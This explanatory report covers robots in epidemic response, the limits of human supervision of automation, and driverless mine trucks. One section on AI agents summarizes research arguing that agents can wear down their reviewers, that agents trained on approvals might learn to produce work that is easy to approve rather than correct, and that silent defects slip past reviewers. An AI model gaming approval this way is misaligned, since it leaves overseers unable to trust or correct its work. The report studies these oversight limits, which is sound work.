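*Applications of Robots for COVID-19 Response* (Murphy, Gandudi and Adams, 2020) provides the broadest evidence on what robots do in an epidemic. Weekly searches of news reports, social media and scientific papers from 27 March to 4 July 2020 found 262 reports describing 203 uses of robots in 33 countries. A use meant a particular robot doing a particular job because of the pandemic. The robot had to be at work, on trial in a real workplace or due to start by a set date, so laboratory demonstrations didn't count.

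| Who controlled the robot | Uses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A person at a distance | 105 | A doctor talks to a patient through a screen on wheels |
| The machine, following a fixed routine | 74 | A machine processes laboratory tests |
| The machine, for part of the job | 24 | A cleaner wheels a robot into a room and it disinfects the room |

These numbers show how varied the uses were better than they show how common each one was. The researchers searched in English, and they note that a novel robot in a few places may get more press than disinfecting machines in hundreds of hospitals. Each use counted could also involve one robot or a whole fleet.

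Murphy and colleagues argue that most of the remote-controlled applications would never become fully autonomous, because their purpose was to let a person be present from a distance. A doctor who visits a patient through a robot wants to use her own expertise, have an unscripted conversation and show compassion. Better software could still make the robot easier for her to drive.

The argument is convincing for those applications, but it covers less of the data than "most" suggests. Murphy and colleagues count types of application, and put nine of the 17 remote-controlled types in this group (seven in their conclusion). By their figures, those nine types account for at most 50 of the 105 remote-controlled uses. The largest type was quarantine enforcement, with 35 uses, in which police mostly flew drones to look for crowds. Patrol drones aren't meant to provide company, so this argument is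 not a reason to keep a person flying them.

The argument matters most in hospitals. Of the 46 uses in clinical care, 16 let doctors and nurses see patients remotely, and only about five of these involved touching the patient. Another 13 disinfected rooms, 11 delivered meals and medicines, and the remaining six helped with reception, family visits and stock. The robots that worked by themselves therefore mostly did chores, and people still made nearly all the medical judgements.

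Robots often needed a person's help even with chores. A robot might bring a meal to the door, but a nurse had to carry the tray in if the patient was too weak to fetch it. Murphy and colleagues call this a hidden labour cost, though they think such robots can still save time and reduce exposure. Carrying the tray in may be the part of the delivery that most exposes the nurse to infection.

The study didn't measure whether robots prevented infections. The BETR Disinfection study, a large trial published in *The Lancet* in 2017, tested whether ultraviolet machines did, but in patients rather than staff. It compared cleaning methods in nine American hospitals. When staff added an ultraviolet machine to standard cleaning, the next patients in those rooms picked up the bacteria under study about 30% less often. This is good evidence that the light is useful, but it doesn't establish that an ultraviolet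 robot would protect a nurse from Ebola, because the trial concerned bacteria and cleaners still did their usual work.

### The 2014 Ebola workshops

Engineers had planned for many of these uses six years earlier. In November 2014, during the West African epidemic that killed more than 11,000 people, the White House science office and several universities held workshops on robots for Ebola workers. Robin Murphy, the COVID-19 study's lead author, helped organize them.

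According to a 2020 editorial in *Science Robotics* that Murphy co-wrote, the workshops identified three areas where robots could help: clinical care, such as telemedicine and decontamination; logistics, such as deliveries and handling contaminated waste; and reconnaissance, such as checking whether people kept to voluntary quarantine. Most of these ideas left the decisions to people and used machines to keep them farther from the virus.

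Engineers at Duke University later built TRINA, a remote-controlled nursing robot for quarantine areas, which could do simple bedside jobs but worked far more slowly than a nurse. The editorial says funding for such work remained rare and warns that, without sustained research, robots would again not be ready for the next epidemic.

Many of the workshops' ideas did appear in 2020, but often in places unlike an Ebola ward. The hospitals in the COVID-19 data were generally large, and Murphy and colleagues assumed the hospitals had reliable wireless networks and technical support. Of the 104 robot models in the study, 82 were already on sale or existed as prototypes. Robots developed for ordinary hospitals and warehouses were available when the pandemic began, but a robot designed only for Ebola has few customers between epidemics.

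### Which tasks a machine can take over

Care on an infectious ward consists of many tasks, and the case for a machine differs between them.

| Task | Can a machine remove the exposure? | Must judgement go with it? | What a missed intervention costs the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinfection | Partly, since people still wipe what it misses | Very little | Infection from a dirty surface |
| Delivery | Mostly, as far as the bedside | Only the choice of route | A late meal or missed medicine |
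| Sample handling | Mostly, once somebody has taken the sample | Little, since the steps are fixed | A lost or mislabelled sample delays diagnosis |
| Monitoring | Mostly, with cameras and sensors | No, a nurse can watch from outside | Nobody sees him getting worse |
| Swabbing | In principle | No, if a person steers | Injury, or a false negative result |
| Intravenous lines | Rarely | No, but the skill is hard to transmit | Bleeding, or death from dehydration |
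| Triage | Mostly, by keeping a distance | No | The wrong ward, and perhaps a new infection |
| Comforting the dying | Partly, through a screen | No, and a machine is a poor substitute | He dies alone |

The tasks a machine can do unsupervised are mostly ones that required little judgement from the nurse. Disinfection is the best example, but even there, Murphy and colleagues report that most of the hospital robots gave a room a rough dose of ultraviolet light, and a person then wiped the surfaces they had probably missed. The light can't reach the underside of a bed rail or get through a pool of vomit. The robot makes the room safer for the cleaner, but she still has to clean the places where the virus is most likely to have survived.

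Monitoring by camera helps a nurse notice problems more than it helps her respond to them. She can watch ten patients on screens and still make every decision, but she can't touch them. If she sees that a confused patient has pulled out his drip, putting on a protective suit safely can take her a quarter of an hour, and he may be bleeding all that time. The camera is still useful, because without it she might not discover the problem until her next round.

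Swabbing seems to suit a robot because the movement is short and brings a nurse's face close to the patient's. The COVID-19 data include a throat-swab robot from two Chinese institutes. Ebola suits a swabbing robot less well, because laboratories normally test a living patient's blood and use mouth swabs mainly for people who have died. A dead body is more infectious than a living patient, a WHO official told Xinhua, and a robot's mistakes can't injure it. Both are good reasons to use a machine, but the body is often in a family's home with mourners around it.

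Intravenous lines are probably the hardest of the eight. Patients with severe Ebola lose a lot of fluid, so a drip can keep them alive, but placing one brings the nurse close to blood and a needle. Engineers at Rutgers University reported in 2020 that their automated device had drawn blood from 87% of 31 volunteers. The device was hand-held, so somebody still stood beside the patient. It also did better when veins were easy to find, and dehydration makes them harder to find. Even if a robot could place the needle, somebody would have to keep it in a delirious patient's arm for days.

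Triage, which means deciding who needs what care and how urgently, requires good judgement but little physical contact. About 90% of patients in this epidemic showed no bleeding at first, according to the same WHO official, and malaria is also common in the region. Software whose rules relied on bleeding would miss most early cases. A nurse can stand two metres away, across a fence, and ask a patient where he has been and whom he has cared for, without a machine. If she mistakenly sends an Ebola patient to a general ward, he may infect other patients and staff, and a malaria patient she sends to the Ebola ward may catch Ebola. A program like DAISY, the hospital prototype that suggests diagnoses, might catch some of her errors while leaving the decision to her.

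Comforting patients is the one task where most of the benefit comes from a person being present. Two of the COVID-19 uses let families visit patients by robot, which is much better than no visit. But the patient still sees them only on a screen, and a frightened patient may want somebody to hold his hand.

Across the eight tasks, the technical difficulty is mainly manual dexterity, and letting the machine make more decisions does little to solve it. A robot that could insert a drip would protect a nurse equally well whether she controlled it remotely or it worked alone.

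### Barriers that keep the clinician in charge

A transparent barrier can remove much of a health worker's exposure without a robot. ALIMA, a medical charity, developed the Cube, a transparent plastic room for one patient with sleeves and gloves built into its sides. A nurse stands outside and reaches through the sleeves to give the patient water, take their temperature or adjust their drip. ALIMA used Cubes in Congo during the Ebola epidemic of 2018 to 2020.

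The Cube is an engineering control, so it ranks above the protective suit in the hierarchy of controls. It can also improve the nurse's supervision of the patient. In a full suit she overheats and has to leave after about an hour, and she can infect herself while taking the suit off. Outside the Cube she can wear much lighter clothing, stay longer and look at the patient whenever she walks past. If he pulls out his drip, she can reach him in seconds.

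For a large part of bedside care, then, there is little trade-off between protection and oversight, because the nurse is both safer and better able to intervene. Remote operation comes close to this only when the connection is good and the robot's hands are nearly as capable as hers.

The Cube has its own limits. A needle can pierce a glove, as it can in a nuclear glovebox, and the sleeves don't reach everywhere, so staff in suits still have to go in for some procedures. Each unit holds one patient, a serious restriction when hundreds fall ill every week. A closed plastic room in a hot country presumably needs cooling, and therefore power. The Cube also protects staff only after somebody recognizes that the patient may have Ebola, which is too late for a nurse in an ordinary clinic who has already examined him for malaria.

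Relatives can stand at the wall and talk to the patient, which may matter as much as the protection. They can see that he is alive and that the staff are caring for him, while families who can't see inside an Ebola ward have to rely on what strangers tell them.

A vaccine would let the nurse work even closer to her patient. Congo has given more than 1,100 health workers Ervebo, a vaccine against the Zaire strain of Ebola, according to Anderson. Researchers hope it also offers some protection against the Bundibugyo strain, but they hadn't shown this by September.

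### How much patient harm would cancel the benefit

Weighing operators' deaths avoided against deaths from uncaught errors, the break-even comparison roughly shows how good a replacement for nurses would have to be. By early September, 47 health workers had died of Ebola. About 3,000 people had died in all, and in the latest week slightly under 40% of deaths were in treatment centres. If that share held throughout, about 1,200 people had died in the centres.

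Suppose machines had replaced the nurses there and prevented all 47 health workers' deaths. This assumption favours the machines, because some of the workers probably caught the virus elsewhere. If the machines had made deaths in the centres 4% more common, 48 more patients would have died, cancelling the benefit. Missed drips and unnoticed bleeding could easily cause an increase that large.

This calculation leaves out some of the value of protecting nurses. A nurse who survives goes on to treat other patients, and an infected one may pass the virus to them before she knows she is ill. Including these effects would raise the break-even point, perhaps by a lot. It would also strengthen the case for the Cube, which protects nurses without taking them away from the bedside. The 4% matters much less for a robot that only disinfects floors or carries meals, since it adds few new risks of death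 for patients.

### What robots could do in the 2026 response

WHO's bulletin summaries for November and December don't mention robots, but this is very weak evidence about whether anyone is using them, since a few paragraphs on case numbers and security wouldn't be expected to list equipment. The summaries and news reports are more useful for judging what conditions a robot would have to handle.

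One limit is that most deaths happen outside treatment centres. WHO (2026) reports that 452 of the 720 deaths in the three weeks after 28 October (63%) were in the community. A bedside robot or Cube could have helped those patients only if somebody had found them earlier. Finding patients earlier depends on contact tracing, in which health workers list the people each patient may have infected and check on them for three weeks. Officials from Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, told Anderson that each case should produce 40 to 60 names but that most lists were far shorter. Allowing for the missing names, they estimated that tracers were reaching only 19% of contacts.

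Contact tracers could do some of their work by phone, which would reduce their exposure. But WHO lists poor mobile connections among the obstacles to the response, along with insecurity and fear. A remote-controlled robot would have to send its video over the same connections. Many clinics in eastern Congo also lack steady electricity, so a robot would need its own generator or solar panels, and whoever maintained them would also be exposed.

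Armed attacks strengthen the case for working remotely. Xinhua's *Africa CDC warns attacks on health workers hamper Ebola response* (2026) reports 31 security incidents in six months, including 16 assaults on responders and 11 health facilities burned or targeted. Attackers had killed eight health workers by late August, and three more died in an attack on the town of Cantine-Aloya in November. A doctor advising by video from Kinshasa would be safe from the virus and the gunmen, but the nurses and cleaners on the ward would not. A drone could replace a driver in carrying blood samples over a dangerous road. In Murphy and colleagues' laboratory category, drones already made most deliveries of samples and supplies, although a person still had to take the samples.

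Some of the violence comes from the communities the response is meant to help. Health Policy Watch's *Congo Ebola outbreak now third largest on record* (2026) attributes attacks in May largely to anger among people who could not bury their relatives, and partly to a smaller group who thought the outbreak was a hoax. The suspicion remained six months later. ABC News' *Deaths in Congo's Ebola outbreak reach 6,000 as health workers endure attacks* (2026) describes young people in Beni who chased the vehicles of visiting Ebola workers and then attacked the health centre the workers had visited, which didn't treat Ebola patients.

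A robot seems unlikely to calm people who already believe that strangers are taking their relatives away, and it might make things worse, especially if it replaced a nurse from the same town. Trust also affects how many people are infected, because families who avoid treatment centres care for the sick at home without gloves. A machine that protected staff but kept more patients away could therefore increase total exposure, mostly among relatives, who are not counted as health workers.

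Cost further weakens the case for robots. Ultraviolet hospital robots sold for roughly $100,000 each in 2020. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Six Months Into Ebola Bundibugyo Outbreak, Conflict Is Biggest Obstacle To Response* that the International Organization for Migration, which screens travellers for Ebola, is almost $60 million short for its part of the response. Its screening on informal routes has found 71 people with the disease. Each of them could have infected others, so a donor choosing between robots and more screening should probably fund the screening.

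The best reason to hand more work to machines in Congo is a shortage of staff. ABC News' *Congo is running short of health workers* (2026) reports that WHO warned in September that there were too few health workers to run the treatment centres. Remote-controlled robots do little to relieve the shortage because a nurse still has to steer them, although she could do so from another city. Autonomous carts and disinfecting machines would free some of her time, as they did in 2020. Pay is a more immediate problem. Health workers had been striking over late or missing wages since July, and by early September the government had begun to register and pay them in only some places.

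## Can a distant supervisor intervene in time?

A nurse who watches Ebola patients by camera may see a problem immediately but take much longer to reach the bedside. A robot's supervisor can usually get a command to the machine in a second or so, but first she has to notice that something is wrong and understand it. In the ore truck example, those two steps took most of the time, even for an alert supervisor. Decades of research suggest that supervising a reliable machine makes people less alert and, eventually, less skilled.

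### Why watching is harder than operating

The classic account is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mostly about chemical plants and similar industries. Designers often automate a plant because they think operators are unreliable. But they leave operators the tasks they don't know how to automate, which usually include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge, a psychologist, argued that automation makes people worse at both.

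Watching is hard because attention fades. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step round a clock face and report the occasional double step. Within half an hour they were missing more of the double steps. Citing this work, Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge remarked that people can do this without noticing what the numbers are.

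Even a supervisor beside the machine may be unable to check its decisions. If a company installed a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, she can't verify each decision in time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator adjusts a process with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct again. Someone who has spent years monitoring may handle the plant like a beginner, and she will have to take over when the plant is behaving abnormally and requires more skill than usual. She also lacks a feel for what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but a supervisor responding to an alarm has no such time to prepare.

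Later research suggests that some skills fade faster than others. Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots still handled the controls fairly well, but many had trouble tracking their position without a map display or recognizing a failed instrument. This is a concern for remote supervisors because their work is mostly thinking.

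Bainbridge's final irony is that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice. A mine that automates its trucks to save on drivers might have to spend more on training each supervisor. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes a similar problem, the automation conundrum, in which the people overseeing a system become less aware of what it is doing and less able to take over as it becomes more autonomous and reliable.

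### Taking back control

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how automation affects it. Volunteers made decisions in a car navigation task. Some worked unaided, and others had an expert system, a rule-based program whose role ranged from giving advice to making the decision itself. Then the program failed, and everyone had to decide alone.

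People who had relied on the program took longer to decide after it failed, and full automation caused more trouble than partial automation. They had taken in the information about as well as people who worked unaided but understood it less well. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working on the problem to passively following it. If so, a better camera or a clearer screen would not be enough, because these people had already seen what they needed to see. However, the task was simple and short, while a real supervisor may grow bored over months.

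The automation that helps people most in normal operation can leave them less ready for a breakdown. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997), Kaber and Endsley had 30 students eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen, dividing the work between student and computer in ten different ways. While the automation worked, the students got most done when they chose the strategy and the computer carried it out. Having the two devise a strategy together made performance worse. The researchers also made the automation fail three times in each of two trials, leaving the student in manual control for a minute. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports that people recovered worse from failures when the computer had been carrying out the actions.

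Onnasch and colleagues found the same pattern in 2014 when they pooled 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it made people worse at handling failures, especially once the machine chose the action instead of only analysing the information. Most of the experiments used laboratory tasks, and as Jamieson and Skraaning warned, such results don't always carry over to real control rooms.

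### Sixteen search-and-rescue missions

In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) studied 16 missions that were closer to real hazardous work. The missions were based on a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which teams of robots search underground for objects such as ropes, backpacks and a mannequin representing a survivor.

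The first four missions took place in caves, always with an operator, so only the other 12 compare supervision with full autonomy. The operator in the caves steered by hand just 3.6% of the time, which made the researchers wonder whether the robots needed one. For the other 12 missions, they built outdoor courses with ramps, rocks, dark passages and dead ends, and recruited two experts who each had experience of about 100 missions. In each 30-minute run, three or four robots searched for 16 objects. The operator could redirect or steer the robots in six of the runs, but in the other six could only start them and confirm the objects they reported.

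| | Operator could intervene | Robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Average time to first object | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average wait before the operator reviewed a detection | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Safety events | 2 | 3 |

Most of the difference in objects found came from one pair of runs, in which the supervised robots found 14 and the unsupervised robots found seven. An obstacle had narrowed a passage, and the unsupervised robots failed to explore much of the area beyond it. An operator said the robots had only needed someone to steer them past a chair or set a couple of waypoints. Across the other five pairs, the supervised robots found 76 objects and the unsupervised robots found 74, two of which came in just after the time limit.

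Operators therefore mainly prevented the robots from getting stuck, which took about two minutes of steering per run. The robots drove themselves 70% of the time, following the operator's priorities. But when he was directing them, their reports waited longer for his attention, which could matter if a report showed a survivor.

Robinson and colleagues also write that nearly all the riskier events happened in the autonomous runs, because the operator could neither prevent them nor act quickly to limit the damage. In one such run, an operator watched a four-legged Spot robot walk into grass and fall. He would have pulled it back if the rules had let him. This explanation is plausible, but three safety events against two is almost no difference, and a robot also fell into a ditch in one supervised run.

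The experiment may also understate how hard supervision is. The researchers had placed radio relays along the course beforehand, and a safety observer with a stop button followed each robot. One operator said he didn't concentrate much on safety because he knew other people were watching. A real disaster site would have no such observers, since keeping people out is the reason for sending robots.

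After seeing the robots work alone, both operators trusted them more and said they would step in less often. One recalled an earlier cave run in which the operators lost confidence in the robots, took over, and rolled them, damaging the hardware.

### Stepping in too early

Less experienced supervisors may find it harder to know when to leave a robot alone. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels. Everyone watched the same recordings, so they all saw the robot make the same mistakes, such as getting stuck in a narrow passage. Participants could intervene once in each tunnel by giving the robot a point to head for, and the researchers then simulated what it would have done next.

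The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the others. They reacted to obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped or was close to a wall. The 11 people with intermediate experience and the five with the most experience waited until the robot was closer to real failure, giving it a chance to recover on its own.

Waiting was usually the better choice. Robots explored more ground with help from the two more experienced groups than they did alone, while help from novices made no significant difference. Novices often pointed the robot in an unhelpful direction, and some of their interventions left it worse off. Even so, they rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, about the same as the experts' 6.8. The intermediate group's average was 4.2, though only 19 of the 27 people answered the question.

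In the third tunnel, the robot on its own did better than the people who tried to help it. It had no serious trouble until late in the mission, when it entered a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a shorter, unexplored one. Few people noticed, probably because it was still driving smoothly and looked much as it would have on the right route.

The study had only five experienced participants, so its findings about experts are tentative. The participants also knew that the robot might need help within the next few minutes, so the study tested their judgement more than their vigilance. A supervisor in the tenth quiet hour of a shift might intervene late because their attention has lapsed.

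### Three accidents

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. The Patriot software misclassified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the signal that should have identified the aircraft as friendly didn't get through. The British inquiry found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had an incomplete picture of the airspace because their own communications equipment hadn't arrived. Their training had focused on generic threats rather than on recognizing false alarms. They had little time and fired because they believed they were under attack.

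The US Defense Science Board later concluded that the Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. This might suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to one. With so few real targets, even a low false alarm rate can mean that a large share of alarms are false. There was a human in the loop when a Patriot shot down the Tornado, but nearly everything the crew knew came from the system whose mistake they needed to catch.

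In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and failed to predict her path. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and relied on the safety driver, who was looking at her phone until about a second before the collision. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her more slowly. It also criticized Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive. Some months before the crash, the company had cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

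The driver was sitting behind a windscreen with her foot near a brake, so distance did not cause her failure to intervene in time. A remote supervisor would have faced the same boredom, plus a delay and a narrower view.

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, operators overrode an automatic system that had responded correctly. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor, then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water. The operators saw a high water level in one part of the system and, as their training had taught them, worried about overfilling it. Within minutes they sharply cut the emergency flow,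 and about half the core eventually melted.

The president's commission concluded that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. More than a hundred alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators were working hard, but on the wrong problem. For more than two hours, they believed that the valve was closed. Then a supervisor who had just arrived, and had the advantage of coming to the problem without that belief, suspected the valve and had the leak shut off.

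These accidents are good evidence of how supervision fails, but not of how often, because there is rarely an official inquiry when a supervisor stops a truck in time.

### When many machines need help at once

Even an attentive, well-trained supervisor can intervene too late if several machines need her at the same time. This happened to Waymo's remote assistants during the San Francisco power cut, when too many taxis sent confirmation requests at once.

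Remote assistants can quickly become overloaded. Suppose a company has 1,000 driverless taxis and 70 assistants. On an ordinary evening, each taxi needs help once every 20 minutes and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, so about 25 assistants are busy at any time and the company seems overstaffed. Then the traffic lights fail in a third of the city and 330 taxis need help at once. Taxis elsewhere still occupy about 17 assistants. The other 53 can answer 106 requests a minute, so the last taxi waits about three minutes at its junction.

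Three minutes is long enough for taxis to start blocking one another. An assistant then has to work out which car must move first. If each request takes two minutes to resolve as a result, the same 53 assistants clear only about 26 requests a minute, and the last taxi waits more than 12 minutes. The company would need about 347 assistants to answer every taxi immediately. On an ordinary evening, all but 25 of them would have nothing to do and would presumably become bored, as Bainbridge's operators did.

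Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests. It later explained that it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and that it would give the cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This is probably sensible for a four-way stop, but it deals with the shortage of supervision by reducing how much the cars receive. The stalled taxis were also fairly safe while they waited, whereas a fleet of mine trucks waiting in a flooding tunnel would be in danger.

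### Supervising AI agents

AI agents now pose a faster version of the same problem. These programs, usually built on language models, carry out multi-step tasks, such as rewriting code or making payments, with little human direction. They are starting to control physical equipment too. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic previewed a common standard through which agents could find and operate many kinds of device.

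*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that such agents wear down the people who oversee them. An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them. It keeps asking for permission, so its user gets into the habit of approving. Because the agent does the work, the user also loses practice at the skills needed to judge it. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, agents may learn to produce work that is easy to approve rather than correct.

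Many people who use agents are already familiar with the first two steps. The loss of skill is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from other kinds of AI use and older automation. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility, not something they have observed.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) supports part of the argument. In its experiment, 36 people used a coding agent to complete programming tasks. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed a check that the person could see, and sometimes it contained a silent defect that passed the checks. People readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that couldn't reveal the defect or misread evidence of it. In earlier interviews, one user explained how this starts: "Once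 I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

Asking for approval more often may not help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that the safest policy sends a human reviewer only some of an agent's actions, because each request uses up some of her attention. In a hypothetical example, an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. One filter sends the reviewer 50 actions, including eight of the dangerous ones, and she catches 90% of those, or about seven. Another sends her 500, including all ten, but she is so tired that she catches only half, or five. The best share to send will depend on the reviewer and the work.

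For now, most companies seem to let their agents take only a few steps without human intervention. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 systems in use, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. It also describes two systems with nearly the same accuracy. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39% of its work and the other 30%. A buyer who compares only accuracy could therefore underestimate how many supervisors a system will need.

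Overload may also go unnoticed for a long time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it oversight saturation and warns that it can set in well before a failure gets through. While the agents make no serious mistakes, the results are the same whether a reviewer reads everything or nothing. Someone supervising an agent that opens valves usually can't undo its errors, whereas a programmer can often undo an agent's error by restoring an old version of a file.

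### Which remedies work

Better alerts have the most direct support, at least for faults that a machine can detect. The people who missed silent defects in the coding experiment did well when something visibly failed. Most of the tunnel supervisors, especially the novices, wanted the robot to ask for help. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Andersson and Othman, 2026), a study of 33 people, supervisors of a simulated ground vehicle felt more responsible for it when it sent them requests to take over, and they didn't report more mental workload. That is encouraging, but feeling responsible doesn't ensure that a supervisor will intervene in time.

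A machine can't alert its supervisor to a problem it has misidentified, as Uber's car misidentified Herzberg. At Three Mile Island, more alarms would only have added to the confusion. Even useful advice takes time to read. A U.S. Air Force review of about four decades of research found that decision aids can slow people down, often while improving their accuracy less than designers hoped.

Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She warned against graceful degradation because it can hide a fault until the operator has little time to respond. A truck that continues at half speed after losing a sensor should therefore clearly alert its supervisor to the fault.

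Giving each supervisor fewer machines shortens queues, as the taxi example shows. Robinson and colleagues cite research in which people could handle roughly four to eight semi-autonomous robots, and team performance worsened beyond a limit. One of their operators put the limit at four for a half-hour mission. But having fewer machines does not improve vigilance and may reduce it, since watching one reliable truck is even duller than watching six.

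The evidence for practice is more indirect. Experienced people intervened better in the tunnel study, but they differed from the novices in other ways, and nobody trained the novices to see if they caught up. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is too risky. She also pointed out that operators cannot rehearse a fault nobody has thought of, so training should teach general problem-solving. Training partly misled both the Patriot crew and the operators at Three Mile Island. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies Bainbridge's idea to the remedies themselves, including training and procedures, which can also worsen the problem they are meant to solve.

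Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the reviewer catches them. Airport security similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. This at least tests whether reviewers are paying attention, which would otherwise be assumed. In a mine or a reactor, the planted errors should be on a screen, not in the machinery. Bainbridge also warned that a computer made to fail more often on purpose would lose the operator's trust.

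Staged handover, in which control returns to a person gradually, has some support from driving research. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers in a simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over from an automated car. An ore truck at 15 metres a second would cover more than 500 metres in that time. Keeping the supervisor partly involved might shorten the handover, as the 1995 navigation experiment suggests, but *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the evidence for intermediate levels of automation as somewhat mixed. Having the truck slow down or stop first is more dependable, because it gives the supervisor time regardless of how aware she is of the situation.

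Some failures develop within a few seconds, too quickly for a distant supervisor to intervene. Bainbridge thought these required a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the process.

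## Mines: does total harm fall when operators leave?

A haul truck is a good candidate for the kind of automatic response Bainbridge wanted, because on most roads it can brake and stand still. Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023), in *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*, date the first commercial driverless haul trucks to 2008, in Chile and Australia. Mining companies have therefore been replacing drivers, partly for safety, for 18 years, which is probably long enough to check whether fewer people get hurt overall or whether the danger moves from drivers to other people.

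Public evidence about incidents has not kept up with the number of autonomous trucks. About 1,070 were at work worldwide in 2022, two-thirds of them in Australia. According to Nordqvist's *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines before they do on public roads* (2026), a single Chinese company, CiDi, had more than 1,700 driverless vehicles at about 30 quarries and coal mines, mostly in China, by July 2026. But Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched worldwide for detailed accounts of incidents with automated mining equipment and found them only in Australia.

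### How a driverless haul truck works

The BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* describes Greater Nammuldi, an iron ore mine in Western Australia where the mining company Rio Tinto runs more than 50 driverless trucks. Each truck follows a set course, and a "permission line" on a digital map shows the stretch of road it is about to use. Anyone driving an ordinary vehicle into the trucks' gated zone needs accurate GPS and has to log on first. A controller confirms over the radio that the vehicle appears on the map, and the software then draws a virtual bubble around it. The trucks slow down or stop to keep clear of the bubble.

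The trucks also have lasers and radar at the front and back to detect obstacles that aren't on the map, such as a rock that has fallen off another truck. Every vehicle has a red emergency button that can stop the system. If a truck loses its radio link, it stops by itself.

The controllers work in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, and each looks after about 25 trucks. They can't see or feel the road, so they depend on people at the mine to tell them when it is slippery.

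This arrangement works well as long as the map matches the ground and everyone in the zone appears on it. In both Western Australian incidents described below, one of those conditions failed.

### The companies' safety figures

Brandon Craig, who ran the mining company BHP's iron ore business in Western Australia, gave investors the best-known figure in October 2022. AMSJ's *Mining giant accelerates automation after fewer accidents* quotes him comparing Jimblebar, a mine with driverless trucks, with BHP's mines without them. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, a University of Queensland white paper by Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), reports two other comparisons.

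| Where the data come from | What they count | Period | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BHP, speaking to investors | Collision incidents at Jimblebar | Not given | BHP's mines without driverless trucks | 75% fewer |
| Incidents recorded by Jimblebar | All haul truck incidents, with and without drivers | The four years around the trucks' introduction | The same mine at the start of the period | Rate fell by more than 90% |
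| Rio Tinto, at an industry forum in 2023 | Near-misses that could have been collisions | Not given | Rio Tinto's sites with drivers | Roughly a tenth as many |

A large improvement is plausible because driving a haul truck is monotonous and software doesn't get tired. According to the Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate's *Incident periodical* (2023), reports of 25 serious incidents over eight months mentioned a microsleep, a few seconds of involuntary sleep. In 80% of these incidents, the worker was operating a dump truck. One driver woke when the loaded truck hit the bank in the middle of the road.

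But companies supplied all three figures, and BHP was explaining to investors why it was buying more of the trucks. Mines also differ in their roads, weather and traffic. Jimblebar did 75% better than its sister mines and over 90% better than its own past, so the size of the improvement depends on the comparison. Langford points out in the trade publication Skillings that such results don't establish a reduction rate for the whole industry.

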